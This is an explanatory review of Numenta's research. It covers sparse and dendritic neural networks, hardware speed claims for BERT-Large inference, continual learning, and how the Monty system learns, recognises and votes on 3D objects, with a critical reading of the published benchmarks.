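Numenta's first results concerned accuracy rather than speed. In *How Can We Be So Dense?*, Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019) turned HTM's spatial pooler into a layer for use in any deep network. They permanently set a random subset of the weights to zero. For each input, the layer keeps its *k* largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, and boosting makes units that have rarely been kept more likely to be chosen.

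They expected such a layer to resist noise for the same reason that HTM's dendrite segments do, because unrelated sparse patterns barely overlap.

To test this, they trained networks on clean images of handwritten digits and then turned up to half the pixels in the test images nearly white. They counted correct answers at 11 noise levels, from none to 50 per cent. As average accuracy over all the levels, their results were:

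| Network | Accuracy without noise | Average over all noise levels |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 99.3% | 88% |
| Sparse activity and sparse weights | 99.1% | 94% |
| Sparse activity, dense weights | 98.2% | 91% |
| Last hidden layer with sparse weights but dense activity | 98.9% | 64% |

Most of the benefit came from sparse activity. Sparse weights helped a little when activity was also sparse. But the network in the last row, where any unit in the last hidden layer could be active, did far worse than the dense network.

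On recordings of spoken words without added noise, the sparse network was as accurate as the best dense network. When the recordings were mixed with white noise, it got about 29 per cent more answers right, summed over the noise levels. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, did not close the gap.

These gains are real, but the tasks were easy and the noise was artificial. Engineers often make a dense network robust by including noisy examples in its training, and Ahmad and Scheinkman did not compare their networks with one trained that way. Their sparse speech network also ran no faster than the dense one in standard deep learning software, even though it needed about a tenth as many multiplications between its convolutional layers and a twentieth as many going into its hidden layer.

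### Packing sparse networks onto a chip

Hunter and colleagues got around the problem by packing the sparse weights into a dense array. Suppose five units each connect to two of the same ten inputs, and no two units share an input. The chip can store their weights in a single row of ten, with a label on each weight that identifies its unit. If only inputs 3 and 7 are active, the chip fetches the third and seventh weights, does two multiplications, and sends each product to the unit on the label. A dense layer would need 50 multiplications. Hunter and colleagues call this method complementary sparsity. It restricts which weights can be non-zero, but they report that this did not reduce accuracy in practice.

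They built it on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The task was to recognise single spoken words. The dense network had about 2.5 million weights and the sparse one about 128,000, with roughly 10 to 12 per cent of its units active, and both were between 96.4 and 96.9 per cent accurate. On a large data-centre card from Xilinx, they processed this many words per second:

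| Network | One copy | Speed-up | Chip filled with copies | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 3,049 | 1 | 12,195 | 1 |
| Sparse weights only | 35,714 | 11.7 | 689,655 | 56.5 |
| Sparse weights and activity | 102,564 | 33.6 | 1,369,863 | 112.3 |

Sparse networks take up less room, so 20 copies of the doubly sparse network fitted on the card, compared with four of the dense one. The doubly sparse network also fitted on a small chip meant for household devices and similar uses, which the dense network was too large for. On that chip it ran about 15 times as fast as a single dense copy on the big card.

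The figure of 112 overstates what sparsity contributed. The dense network's first layer does about 1.25 million of its 13.9 million multiplications. The version with only sparse weights left that layer dense, so it can't have cut the total by more than a factor of about 11, yet a chip filled with copies of it ran 56 times as fast as one filled with copies of the dense network. The rest of the speedup probably came from the circuit layout. The researchers designed their circuits around this one network, whereas the dense version ran on Xilinx's general-purpose building blocks. Those blocks were carefully optimised by hand, so the baseline wasn't weak.

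Adding sparse activity to sparse weights made the network two to three times as fast, although it should have removed about nine-tenths of the remaining multiplications in most layers. Finding the active units and routing their products takes up circuitry, and the first layer still gets a dense input.

On an ordinary 24-core Intel processor, Hunter and colleagues tried the sparse network with several common programs for running neural networks. Two ran it no faster than the dense network, and the best ran it about three times as fast, although it had only one-twentieth as many weights. None of the programs took advantage of sparse activity. Numenta's convincing demonstration was therefore limited to a small network on a different type of chip, which few AI developers used.

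### How dendrites reduce forgetting

Training a deep network on a second task changes weights that the first task depended on, and performance on the first task collapses, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Avoiding Catastrophe*, Iyer, Grewal and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent it with active dendrites.

Each unit in their network has ordinary weights for its input and several dendrite segments, which have separate weights for a context signal. The context signal is a list of numbers that represents the current task. The unit computes

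output = (*w* · *x* + *b*) × σ(*d*)

The bracket is the usual weighted sum of the input *x*, with weights *w* and a constant *b*. Each segment computes its own weighted sum of the context, and *d* is the sum furthest from zero. The function σ maps *d* to a value between 0 and 1, so a strongly positive *d* leaves the unit's output almost unchanged and a strongly negative one reduces it nearly to zero. The layer then keeps only its largest outputs, as in Ahmad and Scheinkman's networks.

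For example, suppose two units compete for one place, and their weighted sums are 2 and 3. In task A, the first unit's chosen segment gives 3 and the second's gives −2. Since σ(3) is about 0.95 and σ(−2) about 0.12, the outputs are 1.9 and 0.36, and the first unit wins even though it had the smaller sum. In task B the segment responses are swapped, so the outputs are 0.24 and 2.9, and the second unit wins.

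Training adjusts only the winning units and, among each winner's segments, only the one that responded most strongly. Training on task B therefore doesn't change the first unit's weights. In a network with thousands of units, each task uses its own small subnetwork, which partly overlaps with the others. Iyer and colleagues confirmed this by recording which units were active in each task. This resembles HTM's temporal memory, where context determines which cell in a mini-column fires, but here context scales a unit's output and an overall objective guides the learning.

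### Scrambled digits

In the main test of forgetting, the network had to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled in a different fixed way for each task. It learned up to 100 tasks in turn, without revisiting earlier ones, and was then tested on all of them. It used the same ten output units for every task, so guessing would score 10 per cent.

At test time, the network had to infer which task an image came from. For each task it had stored a prototype, the average of that task's training images, and it used the prototype closest to the new image as its context. In one version, it also had to detect task changes during training by running a statistical test on each new batch of images.

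| Method | 10 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Dendrites, with the task identified during training | 94.6% | 81.4% |
| Dendrites, with the task inferred during training | 94.3% | 76.9% |
| Dendrites and Synaptic Intelligence, with the task identified during training | 97.2% | 91.6% |

Synaptic Intelligence is an existing method that slows changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It acts on individual weights, while dendrites act on whole units, so it makes sense that combining them did better than using either alone. The paper's discussion reports more than 90 per cent on 100 tasks for "an almost identical network", but only the combination reached that result.

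Iyer and colleagues also compared their network with context-dependent gating, which assigns each task a fixed set of units in advance and needs the task's identity even at test time. The dendrite network did better on large numbers of tasks. When each method was combined with Synaptic Intelligence, context-dependent gating did slightly better, though having the task's identity made its problem easier. Using only dendrites or only sparse activity worked much worse than using both.

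The result is good for this test, but the test suits the method because scrambling the pixels gives each task a very different average image. The nearest prototype is therefore a reliable guide to which task an image belongs to. If the tasks were to tell dogs from wolves and then cats from foxes, the average photographs might look much alike. The version that inferred the task during training also kept earlier training images in memory to compare with new batches. A system that can keep old examples could avoid forgetting more simply by training on them again.

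The dendrites also make the network much larger. With 100 tasks, it had 100 segments on every unit and about 324 million weights, compared with 5.8 million in an ordinary network of similar shape. Iyer and colleagues point out that there are only 100 possible contexts after training, so an engineer could replace all the segments with a table of scaling factors, which would shrink the network to 3.4 million numbers. A version with only ten segments per unit, and 35 million weights, still reached 78.5 per cent accuracy.

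### A robot arm with ten jobs

The second test used Meta-World, a simulation in which one robot arm learns ten jobs, such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg. The arm practised all ten together, so the danger was interference between jobs rather than forgetting an earlier one. Here the researchers gave both the network and the comparison network the identity of the job.

Averaged over ten runs, the dendrite network succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time at the end of training, compared with 76.6 per cent for a standard dense network. The gap was widest on hard tasks such as picking up an object and placing it somewhere, where the figures were 47.7 and 17.3 per cent. The dense network had about half a million more weights, and an even larger one reached 73.1 per cent. Results varied a lot between runs, but when the researchers took the best of several runs for each starting point, the dendrite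 network still led by 95.6 to 88.2 per cent.

This is a solid improvement over the baseline from Meta-World's creators. Iyer and colleagues discuss more specialised methods, including some that choose modules for each task or adjust conflicting training signals, but did not compare their network with them. They also did not test a sparse network without dendrites on the robot.

In an experiment in the paper's appendix, the network still succeeded 85.6 per cent of the time with one dendritic segment per unit instead of ten. When the context is just the task's number, one segment amounts to a list of ten scaling factors, one for each task. Ten segments can't compute anything more, though they may make learning easier. The experiments therefore support scaling each unit's output according to the task, but they are weak evidence that artificial neurons need many dendrites.

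### Language models on ordinary processors

Numenta's commercial work moved from FPGAs to Intel's processors. Intel's fourth-generation Xeon server chips added instructions called AMX for multiplying blocks of numbers. Numenta combined AMX with older Intel instructions and software for managing sparsity, according to ServeTheHome's *Numenta Has the Secret to AI Inference on CPUs*, an article Intel had suggested.

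The headline figures come from the companies themselves. They concern BERT-Large, a language model from Google that businesses use to classify and search text, and which does not write replies as a chatbot does. Intel's *Numenta Delivers Powerful Inference Performance* gives these results for short texts:

- Numenta's version on the new Intel chips handled 123 times as many texts as the standard model on AMD's Milan processors, when each answer had to arrive within 10 milliseconds.
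- It handled 35 times as many as an Nvidia A100 graphics chip (GPU) working on one text at a time, and nine times as many when the GPU worked on eight texts together.

For long documents, Intel reported a twenty-fold gain over the AMD chips, using a Xeon with fast memory built into the processor.

The figure of 123 combines better software with a better chip. In its breakdown of the 10-millisecond test, Intel attributes a factor of about three to its new chip generation and a further factor of 19 to Numenta. Their product, 57, is close to the 62-fold gain over the previous Xeon that Numenta announced. The factor of 19 is therefore the fairest measure of Numenta's contribution, but it compares Numenta's specially trained model with the standard one, and it is unclear how much of the gain came from sparse weights rather than other changes.

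The comparison with Nvidia also favors Numenta. GPUs are built to process many texts in parallel, so processing one at a time leaves most of the chip idle. With eight texts at a time, the gap shrank from 35 times to nine. The first figure might well matter to a bank that has to check each message as it arrives, but a company with thousands of documents waiting would use a much larger batch.

NuPIC, the product that followed, came with a library of ready-trained models. Ahmad told GamesBeat that software engineers could use it without expertise in deep learning. Most companies continued to deploy GPUs after version 2.0 launched in 2024, although Ahmad had asked in Numenta's announcement, "Why would anyone want to deploy GPUs anymore?" A profile of Numenta on Intel's website says that some of the world's 100 largest companies trusted NuPIC, but it doesn't name them. There seems to be no independent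 test of the speed claims, and no later version of the product is easy to find.

### Where mainstream research went instead

A different kind of sparsity spread through the industry. A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into many blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each piece of text. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion of them (5.5 per cent) for each piece.

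Each expert is dense, so a GPU can multiply it at full speed and skip the others. This avoids the scattered numbers that held back Numenta's networks on ordinary chips. Much like Numenta's dendrites, the router sends different inputs through different subnetworks. But other researchers proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, and a team at Google applied them to large language networks in 2017, two years before Ahmad and Scheinkman's paper.

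Some researchers still pursue the finer-grained kind of sparsity. *Spark Transformer* (2025) aims to restore sparse activity in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and cites a review of sparse firing in the neocortex that Numenta's papers also cite. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues designed a storage format for sparse models and software to run them on Nvidia's GPUs. Researchers are thus still working on the problem of matching chips to scattered numbers, which Numenta worked on in 2021, and are now trying to solve it on the GPUs that Ahmad expected customers to abandon.

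Opinions differ on how hard continual learning will be. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning in language models a major bottleneck to general intelligence, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought it might be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

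Recent methods share some features with Numenta's. A 2025 paper by Lin and colleagues, listed in Gwern Branwen's *'continual learning' directory*, describes fine-tuning only a sparse part of a model's memory. Like the winner-take-all step, this limits how much new learning can overwrite. In May 2026, North Carolina State University (NC State, 2026) presented CHEEM, a method for vision transformers that changes the network's structure to suit each new task. It identifies an image's task by comparing the image with stored task averages, much as Iyer and colleagues did. Its designers report that on two demanding sets of image tasks, CHEEM came close to the accuracy of retraining the whole network for each task.

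Both CHEEM and Numenta's dendrite network assume that experience arrives as a series of separate tasks. An office assistant learning from its daily work would not get its experience divided this way, because a single conversation might correct a fact, teach it a new procedure and change a customer's preferences.

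## How does the Monty system learn and recognise objects?

Monty is a program that moves a sensor over an object, records what the surface is like at each place, and later recognises the object by comparing new sensor readings with those records. Its overall design comes from the thousand-brains theory, so each module holds its own models of whole objects. Its calculations are mostly three-dimensional geometry, and it uses no deep network or simulated neurons. Leadholm and colleagues set out the equations in 2025.

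### The parts and their messages

A Monty system has sensor modules, learning modules and a motor system. Each sensor module turns the raw data from one small patch into a short message. A learning module stores models of objects and uses them to identify what its sensor is touching or looking at. The motor system moves the sensors. The simplest system has one module of each kind, and engineers can add more.

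The parts communicate in a format called the Cortical Messaging Protocol, in which every message is a pose plus any features found there:

message = (location, orientation, features)

The location is a point in a three-dimensional coordinate system that all the modules share, centred on the system's body. For a sensor, the orientation describes which way the surface faces and in which directions it curves most and least. The wall of a mug, for example, faces outwards, curves most around the mug and does not curve at all from top to bottom. The features include colour and the amount of curvature.

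In the published tests, a simulated camera recorded colour and depth in a patch of 64 × 64 pixels, zoomed in on a small part of the object. The sensor module passed on a reading for only the central point. Engineers can also set it to send a reading only when it has changed noticeably. A wider view helped the system find the object at the start and return to it after slipping off, but the learning modules did not receive it.

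Because messages share a common format, nothing in a learning module depends on whether its input came from a camera or a touch sensor. A programmer can therefore add a new kind of sensor by writing only a new sensor module. A learning module's output, an object and its pose, has the same format as its input, so one learning module can feed another, though Leadholm and colleagues did not test such a stack. Numenta's earlier sequence memory was hard to stack because its output changed with every input.

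### Learning a mug

To learn a mug, a learning module sets up an empty reference frame and chooses an arbitrary starting location in it. After each movement, it subtracts the last sensed location from the new one:

movement = new sensed location − previous sensed location

This movement is relative to the body, whereas the model needs movements relative to the mug. Let *R* be the rotation that takes the mug from its orientation in the model to its present one. The inverse, *R*⁻¹, undoes that rotation, so the module calculates

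new location on mug = old location on mug + *R*⁻¹ × movement

Suppose the mug lies on its side with its rim to the right, and the sensor moves three centimetres to the right. *R* is a quarter turn clockwise, so *R*⁻¹ is a quarter turn anticlockwise, and the movement becomes three centimetres upwards, towards the rim. The module rotates the sensed orientation in the same way and stores a point:

stored point = (location on mug, orientation on mug, features)

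The model of the mug is the collection of these points. The module can store a point after one visit, but it does so only if the point differs enough from the existing ones in location or features.

In the published tests, the researchers gave Monty the identity and rotation of each object it was learning. They usually showed each object in 14 rotations, corresponding to the six faces and eight corners of a cube, and Monty used these rotations to fit all the views into one reference frame.

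The labels helped Monty a lot, because without them it would have to recognise the object and its pose before adding to the model. If the rotation *R* were wrong by ten degrees, a point on a handle seven centimetres from the mug's axis would be about 1.2 centimetres out of place, and the error would stay in the model. Leadholm and colleagues say that the system can learn without labels, but they did not test this.

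### Testing hypotheses

During recognition, Monty receives neither the object's name nor its rotation. The learning module keeps a list of hypotheses, each with four parts:

hypothesis = (object, rotation, location on the object, evidence)

After the first sensation, every stored point on every known object is a place where the sensor might be. For each point, the module calculates the rotation that would make the stored surface line up with the sensed one:

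*R* = sensed orientation × (stored orientation)⁻¹

For example, a stored point on the mug's wall might face east in the model, while the sensed surface faces up. If the sensor is at that point, the mug must be lying with its east side up. If the sensed surface also has no curvature from left to right, the mug's long axis must run from left to right. But the rim could be at either end, because curvature along a line is the same in both directions. Clay and colleagues therefore gave each stored point two possible rotations. A flat surface has no direction of greatest curvature, so it allows more rotations.

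This calculation lets Monty recognise objects in rotations it has never encountered. Testing a fixed list of rotations in steps of 45 degrees around three axes would instead involve 512 combinations for each point and still miss the rotations in between.

After each movement, the module updates the location in every hypothesis, using that hypothesis's own rotation:

new location = old location + *R*⁻¹ × movement

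It then looks for stored points within a short distance of the new location and compares them with the sensation:

new evidence = old evidence + shape score + feature score

The shape score measures how well the sensed orientation, after the module has rotated it by *R*⁻¹, matches the stored one. Clay and colleagues let it range from −1 for a bad mismatch to +1 for a good match. The feature score ranges from 0 to +1. If no stored point is nearby, the hypothesis's score falls by 1. A single sensation can therefore change a score by between −1 and +2.

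Only shape can lower a score because an object's shape is usually a better guide to what it is than its colour. Leadholm and colleagues give the example of a heart symbol, which people associate with red but recognise in any colour.

Colour still matters, because Monty's decision depends on the gaps between scores. The Thousand Brains Project's *Evidence Based Learning Module* gives the example of a sensor that starts on a red part of a cylinder, moves up, and then moves right onto a blue part. Hypotheses that predicted blue at the last location gain up to one point for colour, while those that predicted red gain nothing and so fall behind without losing points. A bad mismatch in shape puts a hypothesis two points behind a perfect match, and a mismatch in colour puts it at most one point behind.

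To save computation, the module stops updating hypotheses that fall too far behind the leading one. A few bad readings early on could therefore make it stop updating the correct hypothesis.

### When does it stop?

The module gives its answer when one hypothesis is far enough ahead of all the others:

leader's evidence − margin > evidence of every other hypothesis

With a larger margin, Monty takes longer but makes fewer mistakes. If no hypothesis gets far enough ahead within a set number of steps, such as 500, Monty reports the leading one anyway. Read literally, the rule would let two hypotheses a millimetre apart on the same mug stop each other from ever winning, so the software presumably treats such near-duplicates as one.

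Some objects would never satisfy this rule. A plain bowl feels the same however far someone turns it around its vertical axis, so the evidence can't single out one rotation. Monty therefore lists the rotations whose evidence is within the margin of the highest. If they all belong to the same object and the list hardly changes for five steps in a row, Monty stops and reports that the rotations are equivalent.

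Leadholm and colleagues define symmetric poses as those that the system cannot distinguish by moving and sensing. This definition is useful for a robot, because a pencil writes equally well after it rolls between the fingers but not after it turns end to end. Symmetry also depends on where the sensor can go. A fixed camera that can't see a mug's handle might treat several rotations of the mug as equivalent.

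The rule also affects the measured rotation error, because when Monty reported several equivalent rotations, the researchers counted only the one closest to the truth. A system that declared symmetry too readily would seem very accurate, so they used the same five-step setting throughout and separately compared the shapes of the rotated models.

### Choosing where to move

Monty can move its sensor with or without using its models. One type of sensor stays in a fixed position and turns like an eye to look at different places. During learning, it scans in a spiral. During recognition, it looks around the visible side of the object at random, and reverses its last movement if a sudden change in depth indicates that it has moved past the edge.

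The other type works like a fingertip, although it can also detect colour. It turns to face the surface, moves along it, and follows strongly curved parts such as a rim or a handle. Leadholm and colleagues compare this to the way people explore objects by touch. These movements follow a built-in rule that uses only what the sensor is detecting at the time.

The third method uses what Monty has learned. Each learning module contains a goal-state generator, which proposes a location and orientation for the sensor. It takes the leading object and its closest rival, rotates each model according to its best hypothesis, and lays one over the other so that the sensor's supposed location is the same on both. It then finds the place where the models differ most:

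target = the point *p* on the leading model for which (distance from *p* to the nearest point on the rival model) is largest

The generator can also compare two rotations of the same object. It proposes a goal only after a minimum number of steps and once the leading hypothesis has enough evidence. If several learning modules propose goals, the motor system follows the one with the highest confidence, which is the leading hypothesis's evidence divided by the number of observations. In the simulation the sensor jumps straight to the target, whereas a real robot arm would have to find a path around the object.

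The method compares only locations. If two cans have the same shape but different labels, the distance is about zero everywhere, so the calculation can't direct the sensor to the part of the label that would distinguish the cans.

### A mug or a soup can?

The scores in this example are invented. Suppose Monty knows a red mug and a mostly red soup can, both eight centimetres wide and ten centimetres tall, and the sensor lands on the front of the mug. The module needs a lead of 2 points to stop. A real module would follow thousands of hypotheses, but three are enough here:

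| Step | What the sensor finds | Mug, handle on right | Mug, handle on left | Soup can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Curved red wall | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | The same, 3 cm higher | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 3 | The same, 2 cm to the right | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| 4 | A curved bar | 6.3 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

At step 1, only colour separates the hypotheses, because the module chose each rotation to make the shape fit. At step 2, both mug hypotheses gain 1.0 for shape and 0.9 for colour. The can gains 0.9 for shape but only 0.6 for colour, because its label is partly white there. After step 3, the leading mug hypothesis is only 0.1 ahead of the other and 0.7 ahead of the can. The sensor could move over the wall for a long time without showing which hypothesis is correct.

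The goal-state generator now overlays the stored models of the mug and the can. Points on the mug's wall are close to points on the can's wall, but the outermost point of the handle is three centimetres from the nearest part of the can. The sensor jumps there and detects a curved bar. The leading hypothesis gains 1.7 points. If either of the other two were correct, the sensor would be in empty space, so each loses 1 point. The leading hypothesis is now 2.8 points ahead of the next best, and Monty reports a mug with its handle on the right.

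If the handle had been on the left, the sensor would have missed the object, and Monty would have had to return to it before continuing. The target also depends on which object is leading, because it always lies on that object's model. If the can had been leading, the generator would have chosen the centre of its lid, four centimetres from the nearest part of the mug's rim.

### How the modules vote

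Learning modules vote, as columns do in the theory, and in the tests every module could send votes to every other. A module can't simply pass on its own location, because each sensor is at a different place on the object. It first works out where the other sensor should be if its own hypothesis is right:

shift = *R*⁻¹ × (other sensor's location − own sensor's location)

location in the vote = own location on the object + shift

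Suppose two fingers touch a mug held on its side, with the rim to the right and the handle pointing down. Finger A is on the rim, and finger B is on a curved bar 5 centimetres to the left of A and 3 centimetres below it. In the mug's own reference frame, the rim next to the handle is at (4, 10), meaning 4 centimetres out from the central axis and 10 centimetres up from the base. The outermost point of the handle is at (7, 5).

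One of A's hypotheses puts A at (4, 10). Turning the gap between the fingers back by a quarter turn gives 3 centimetres towards the handle and 5 centimetres down, so A's vote puts B at (7, 5). B already has a hypothesis that it is at that point on the handle, and the evidence for that hypothesis goes up.

The rim feels the same on the far side of the mug, so A also has a hypothesis that it is at (−4, 10). Applying the same shift to this location gives (−1, 5), in the empty space inside the mug. B has no hypothesis there, so this vote has no effect.

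Before voting, a module rescales its evidence to between −1 and 1, and it sends only its stronger hypotheses. The receiving module raises the evidence for its own hypotheses according to how close they are to the locations in the votes. Two modules that both have evidence for a mug must therefore also agree on its location and orientation. Modules that vote in this way can tell apart the two metal bars described earlier.

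The fingers don't have to stay a fixed distance apart, because the modules recalculate the shift each time. Votes contain only objects, poses and evidence, so in principle a touch module could vote with a visual one. Leadholm and colleagues tested only patches of vision that moved together, and they let the system stop once two modules had reached an answer.

Voting might make a group of modules more confident than their sensations justify. Module A's votes raise module B's evidence, and B's next votes are based partly on that higher evidence, so A could count its own earlier votes as independent support. The method, as Leadholm and colleagues describe it, does not distinguish what a module has sensed from what it has received in votes.

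### A robot finding its way around a cup

Monty's method closely resembles the particle filter, which roboticists use to locate a robot in a building it has already mapped. The filter spreads thousands of guesses, called particles, over the map. When the robot moves, the filter moves every guess by the same amount and gives more weight to those that fit the new sensor readings. In Monty, the object corresponds to the building and the sensor to the robot. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance.

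Monty scores its guesses differently, however. A particle filter multiplies each guess's weight by the probability of the latest reading, which is equivalent to adding the logarithm of that probability. Monty also adds a number at each step, but its designers chose the scale of the scores, so a lead does not correspond to any particular chance of being right. If the scores were natural logarithms of probabilities, a lead of 2.8 points would mean odds of about 16 to 1. Engineers instead have to find a suitable margin by experiment.

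Particle filters also usually copy strong hypotheses, drop weak ones and change the copies slightly at random, so that new hypotheses keep appearing near the best ones. In the published version of Monty, all the hypotheses come from the first sensation, and each keeps its original rotation. If that rotation were off by five degrees, a location ten centimetres from the starting point would be almost a centimetre out of place.

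Monty's movement errors do not build up with each step, because it calculates each movement as the difference between two sensed locations. When it adds the movements together, every location between the first and the last cancels out, so after 200 steps the total contains only the errors in the first and last readings. This works only because Monty always knows where its sensor is relative to its body, which is easy in a simulation and harder for a real robot. An animal would have to estimate its movements from its muscles and senses, so Monty avoids some of the difficulty that grid cells supposedly solve.

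Robots can also map an unfamiliar place while working out where they are in it, which roboticists call simultaneous localisation and mapping. In the published tests, Monty did these jobs separately, building its models while the researchers supplied the object's pose and estimating poses only after the models were complete.

Others had already applied these methods to objects. Leadholm and colleagues regard the closest system to theirs as one that Browatzki and others developed for a humanoid robot in 2014. It recognised objects with a particle filter, but it compared large images of the object taken from different directions, whereas Monty tracks a small patch in three dimensions. It also had no way to add further sensors. Like Monty, Browatzki's system chose movements that would be informative, and a 2008 method for finding a position on the ocean floor with sonar did something similar.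 Monty's main novelty is that it combines these techniques in modules that each hold complete models and can vote.

The Thousand Brains Project distances its work from Bayesian approaches, arguing in its FAQ that they are often too broad for building practical systems and may need problematic assumptions, such as that uncertainty follows a bell curve. The bell-curve objection is a weak reason for setting Monty apart, because particle filters are Bayesian and do not need that assumption. The project's other reasons, the modular design and the models of whole objects in every module, are better.

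### Which parts of the brain does it leave out?

Monty keeps the general organisation that Hawkins proposes for the neocortex, with narrow sensory patches, reference frames, movement and voting. It leaves out neurons, electrical pulses, dendrites and sparse patterns of activity. It searches its stored coordinates with a k-d tree, a standard data structure for finding nearby points quickly. It rotates movements by multiplying matrices, whereas Hawkins proposes that the thalamus rotates them in the brain.

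Leadholm and colleagues describe the learning step as the simplest form of Hebbian learning, because it links a sensation to the location that is active at the same moment. Monty's software does this by adding an entry to a list. Numenta's simulated columns had a fixed number of cells and ran out of capacity, but Monty adds storage for every new object and point.

Recognition takes longer as Monty stores more points, because each one adds to the hypotheses it must consider after the first sensation. Leadholm and colleagues hope that future versions will merge similar models and build models of complex objects from simpler ones, so a new cup with a familiar handle would not need a completely new set of points.

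## What has Monty been shown to do?

In simulation, Monty can recognise 77 household objects and work out their orientations after scanning each one from 14 angles. It learns with very little computation and hardly forgets old objects when it learns new ones. These results come from tests on single rigid objects identical to the ones Monty had learned. It did worse in scenes with several objects, and much worse on real photographs taken in poor light.

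### Seventy-seven household objects

Leadholm and colleagues published the main results in 2025. They used the YCB set, a collection of mugs, cans, tools and other everyday things that robotics researchers use to compare their systems, and showed the objects to Monty one at a time in a simulator called Habitat. Monty had to name each object and find its rotation. The researchers then made the task harder by adding noise, turning the objects to random new rotations, and replacing every colour with the same blue:

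| Test | Correct names | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rotations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations and noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New rotations and noise, all surfaces blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Guessing would identify 1.3 per cent of the objects correctly. Even in the easiest test, the sensor followed a different path over each object than it had during learning. New rotations lowered accuracy by less than six percentage points, because Monty calculates rotations directly from what it senses.

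The blue test was harsher than removing colour, because it added evidence for any object that Monty had stored as blue. A score of 73 per cent is therefore good, especially as the set includes several cups of similar shape. Leadholm and colleagues conclude that Monty relies mainly on overall shape, whereas image-recognition networks tend to rely on texture. They did not test this contrast directly by giving an image network the blue test. Colour also still mattered to Monty's performance, as its score fell by 15 points without the correct colours.

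The rotation errors make Monty look more accurate than it is, because they cover only the objects it named correctly and because a median hides a minority of large errors. The Thousand Brains Project's *Benchmark Experiments*, an undated collection of its own test results, gives an error of 0.70 radians (40 degrees) for a similar test with new rotations and noise, in which Monty named 87.5 per cent of the objects correctly. If that figure is a mean, as seems likely, Monty usually finds the rotation almost exactly but is sometimes badly wrong, and a robot using the result to grasp an object would need to know when it was wrong.

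The noise test was also fairly gentle. Leadholm and colleagues added errors to the sensor module's output, including location errors of typically two millimetres. When the Thousand Brains Project added errors of about one millimetre to the raw depth readings, accuracy on ten easily distinguished objects fell from 100 to 72 per cent. Small depth errors can make the sensor module misjudge which way a surface faces by more than 70 degrees. The project attributes the drop to the sensor module and does not want the learning modules to tolerate such poor input. That is reasonable, but a robot needs both kinds of module to work.

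In all these tests Monty met the same objects it had learned, so "generalisation" meant recognising a known mug in a new position or colour, not a mug of a different shape. The project tried something like the latter with Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The Thousand Brains Project's *Evaluate on Omniglot Dataset* says that Monty's ability to generalise there "is not great", because people draw the same letter in widely varying shapes. The team expects better results once Monty can model a letter as an arrangement of strokes.

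An outside user reported another problem with the same characters in the forum thread *Why is Monty showing poor rotation robustness in Omniglot tests*. Someone replied that some of the user's settings did not seem to exist in the software, so the complaint is weak evidence against Monty.

### Movement and voting

How the sensor moves makes a large difference. In the project's benchmark with noise and new rotations, Monty was correct 96.5 per cent of the time on the 77 objects when it used the finger-like sensor. With the eye-like sensor it was correct 87.5 per cent of the time and needed about 50 per cent more steps.

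Monty improved only slightly when its finger-like sensor could jump to the place where the two leading hypotheses differed most. Accuracy rose from 95.6 to 96.4 per cent, and the median number of steps fell from 30 to 28. If the researchers used their usual five rotations for each object, that is three more correct answers in 385 trials. Leadholm and colleagues show cases where a single jump was enough to identify the object, for example to tell a spoon from a fork. They expect the method to matter more in harder tasks, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

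Voting reduced the number of steps much more. The researchers gave Monty a grid of neighbouring visual patches, each with its own learning module. As they added modules, the number of steps fell and accuracy stayed about level, but each step involved more computation. In the Thousand Brains Project's benchmark on all 77 objects, one module took 149 steps and 264 seconds per object, while five modules took 66 steps and 843 seconds. A better program could run the modules at the same time, as columns in a brain do, so the extra running time may not be permanent.

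On ten easily distinguished objects, voting did not even reduce the number of steps. Five modules took 53 steps, while a single module with comparable models took 36. Most of those objects could be identified quickly, so voting had little ambiguity to resolve.

### Learning from a few views

Leadholm and colleagues compared Monty with vision transformers. They took one with about 86 million weights, already trained on 14 million photographs, and trained it further on the household objects. They also trained one from scratch. Each network received a single colour-and-depth image of the whole object for every rotation that Monty had scanned. To match these conditions, Monty's sensor stayed in one place and could not jump to the far side of an object.

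After one view of each object, Monty named about 50 per cent of them correctly in new rotations, while the network trained from scratch managed about 30 per cent. Monty reached 88 per cent after eight views. The pre-trained network was about as good as Monty at naming objects from few views, but much worse at finding their rotations. When it had fewer than 32 rotations to learn from, the researchers often could not find training settings that reduced its error. Monty's mean rotation error after eight views was 46 degrees, which is far from precise but much better than guessing.

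The scoring of rotations probably favoured Monty. For a symmetrical object such as a plain bowl, the researchers scored whichever of Monty's equivalent rotations was closest to the truth. The network had to give one answer, and Leadholm and colleagues describe no similar allowance for it. If its answer for the bowl was a quarter turn from the label, it would get an error of 90 degrees, even though the two rotations look identical. Training would also penalise such answers, which makes rotations harder to learn. Specialised networks can correct for symmetry during training, but they need an accurate 3D model of each object to do so.

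Monty also has information that the network lacks. Its programmers built in the geometry of rotation, and the simulator gives it its sensor's exact position and distance from the surface. The network had to learn from 1,078 images how an object's appearance changes as it turns. The researchers did not train it on altered copies of the images, a common way to make up for scarce data, so that both systems would receive the same data. Built-in geometry is a legitimate strength, but the result doesn't show how Monty compares with other systems that have it.

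Several such systems exist, but Leadholm and colleagues tested none of them. Some networks take sets of 3D points as input, and others specialise in finding an object's pose. The benchmark organisation BOP ranks pose-finding methods on real images containing some of the same household objects. Among methods trained on the test objects, SCFlow ranks first, scoring 0.938 out of 1 and taking about half a second per image. Nvidia's FoundationPose scores 0.882 on objects it has not trained on.

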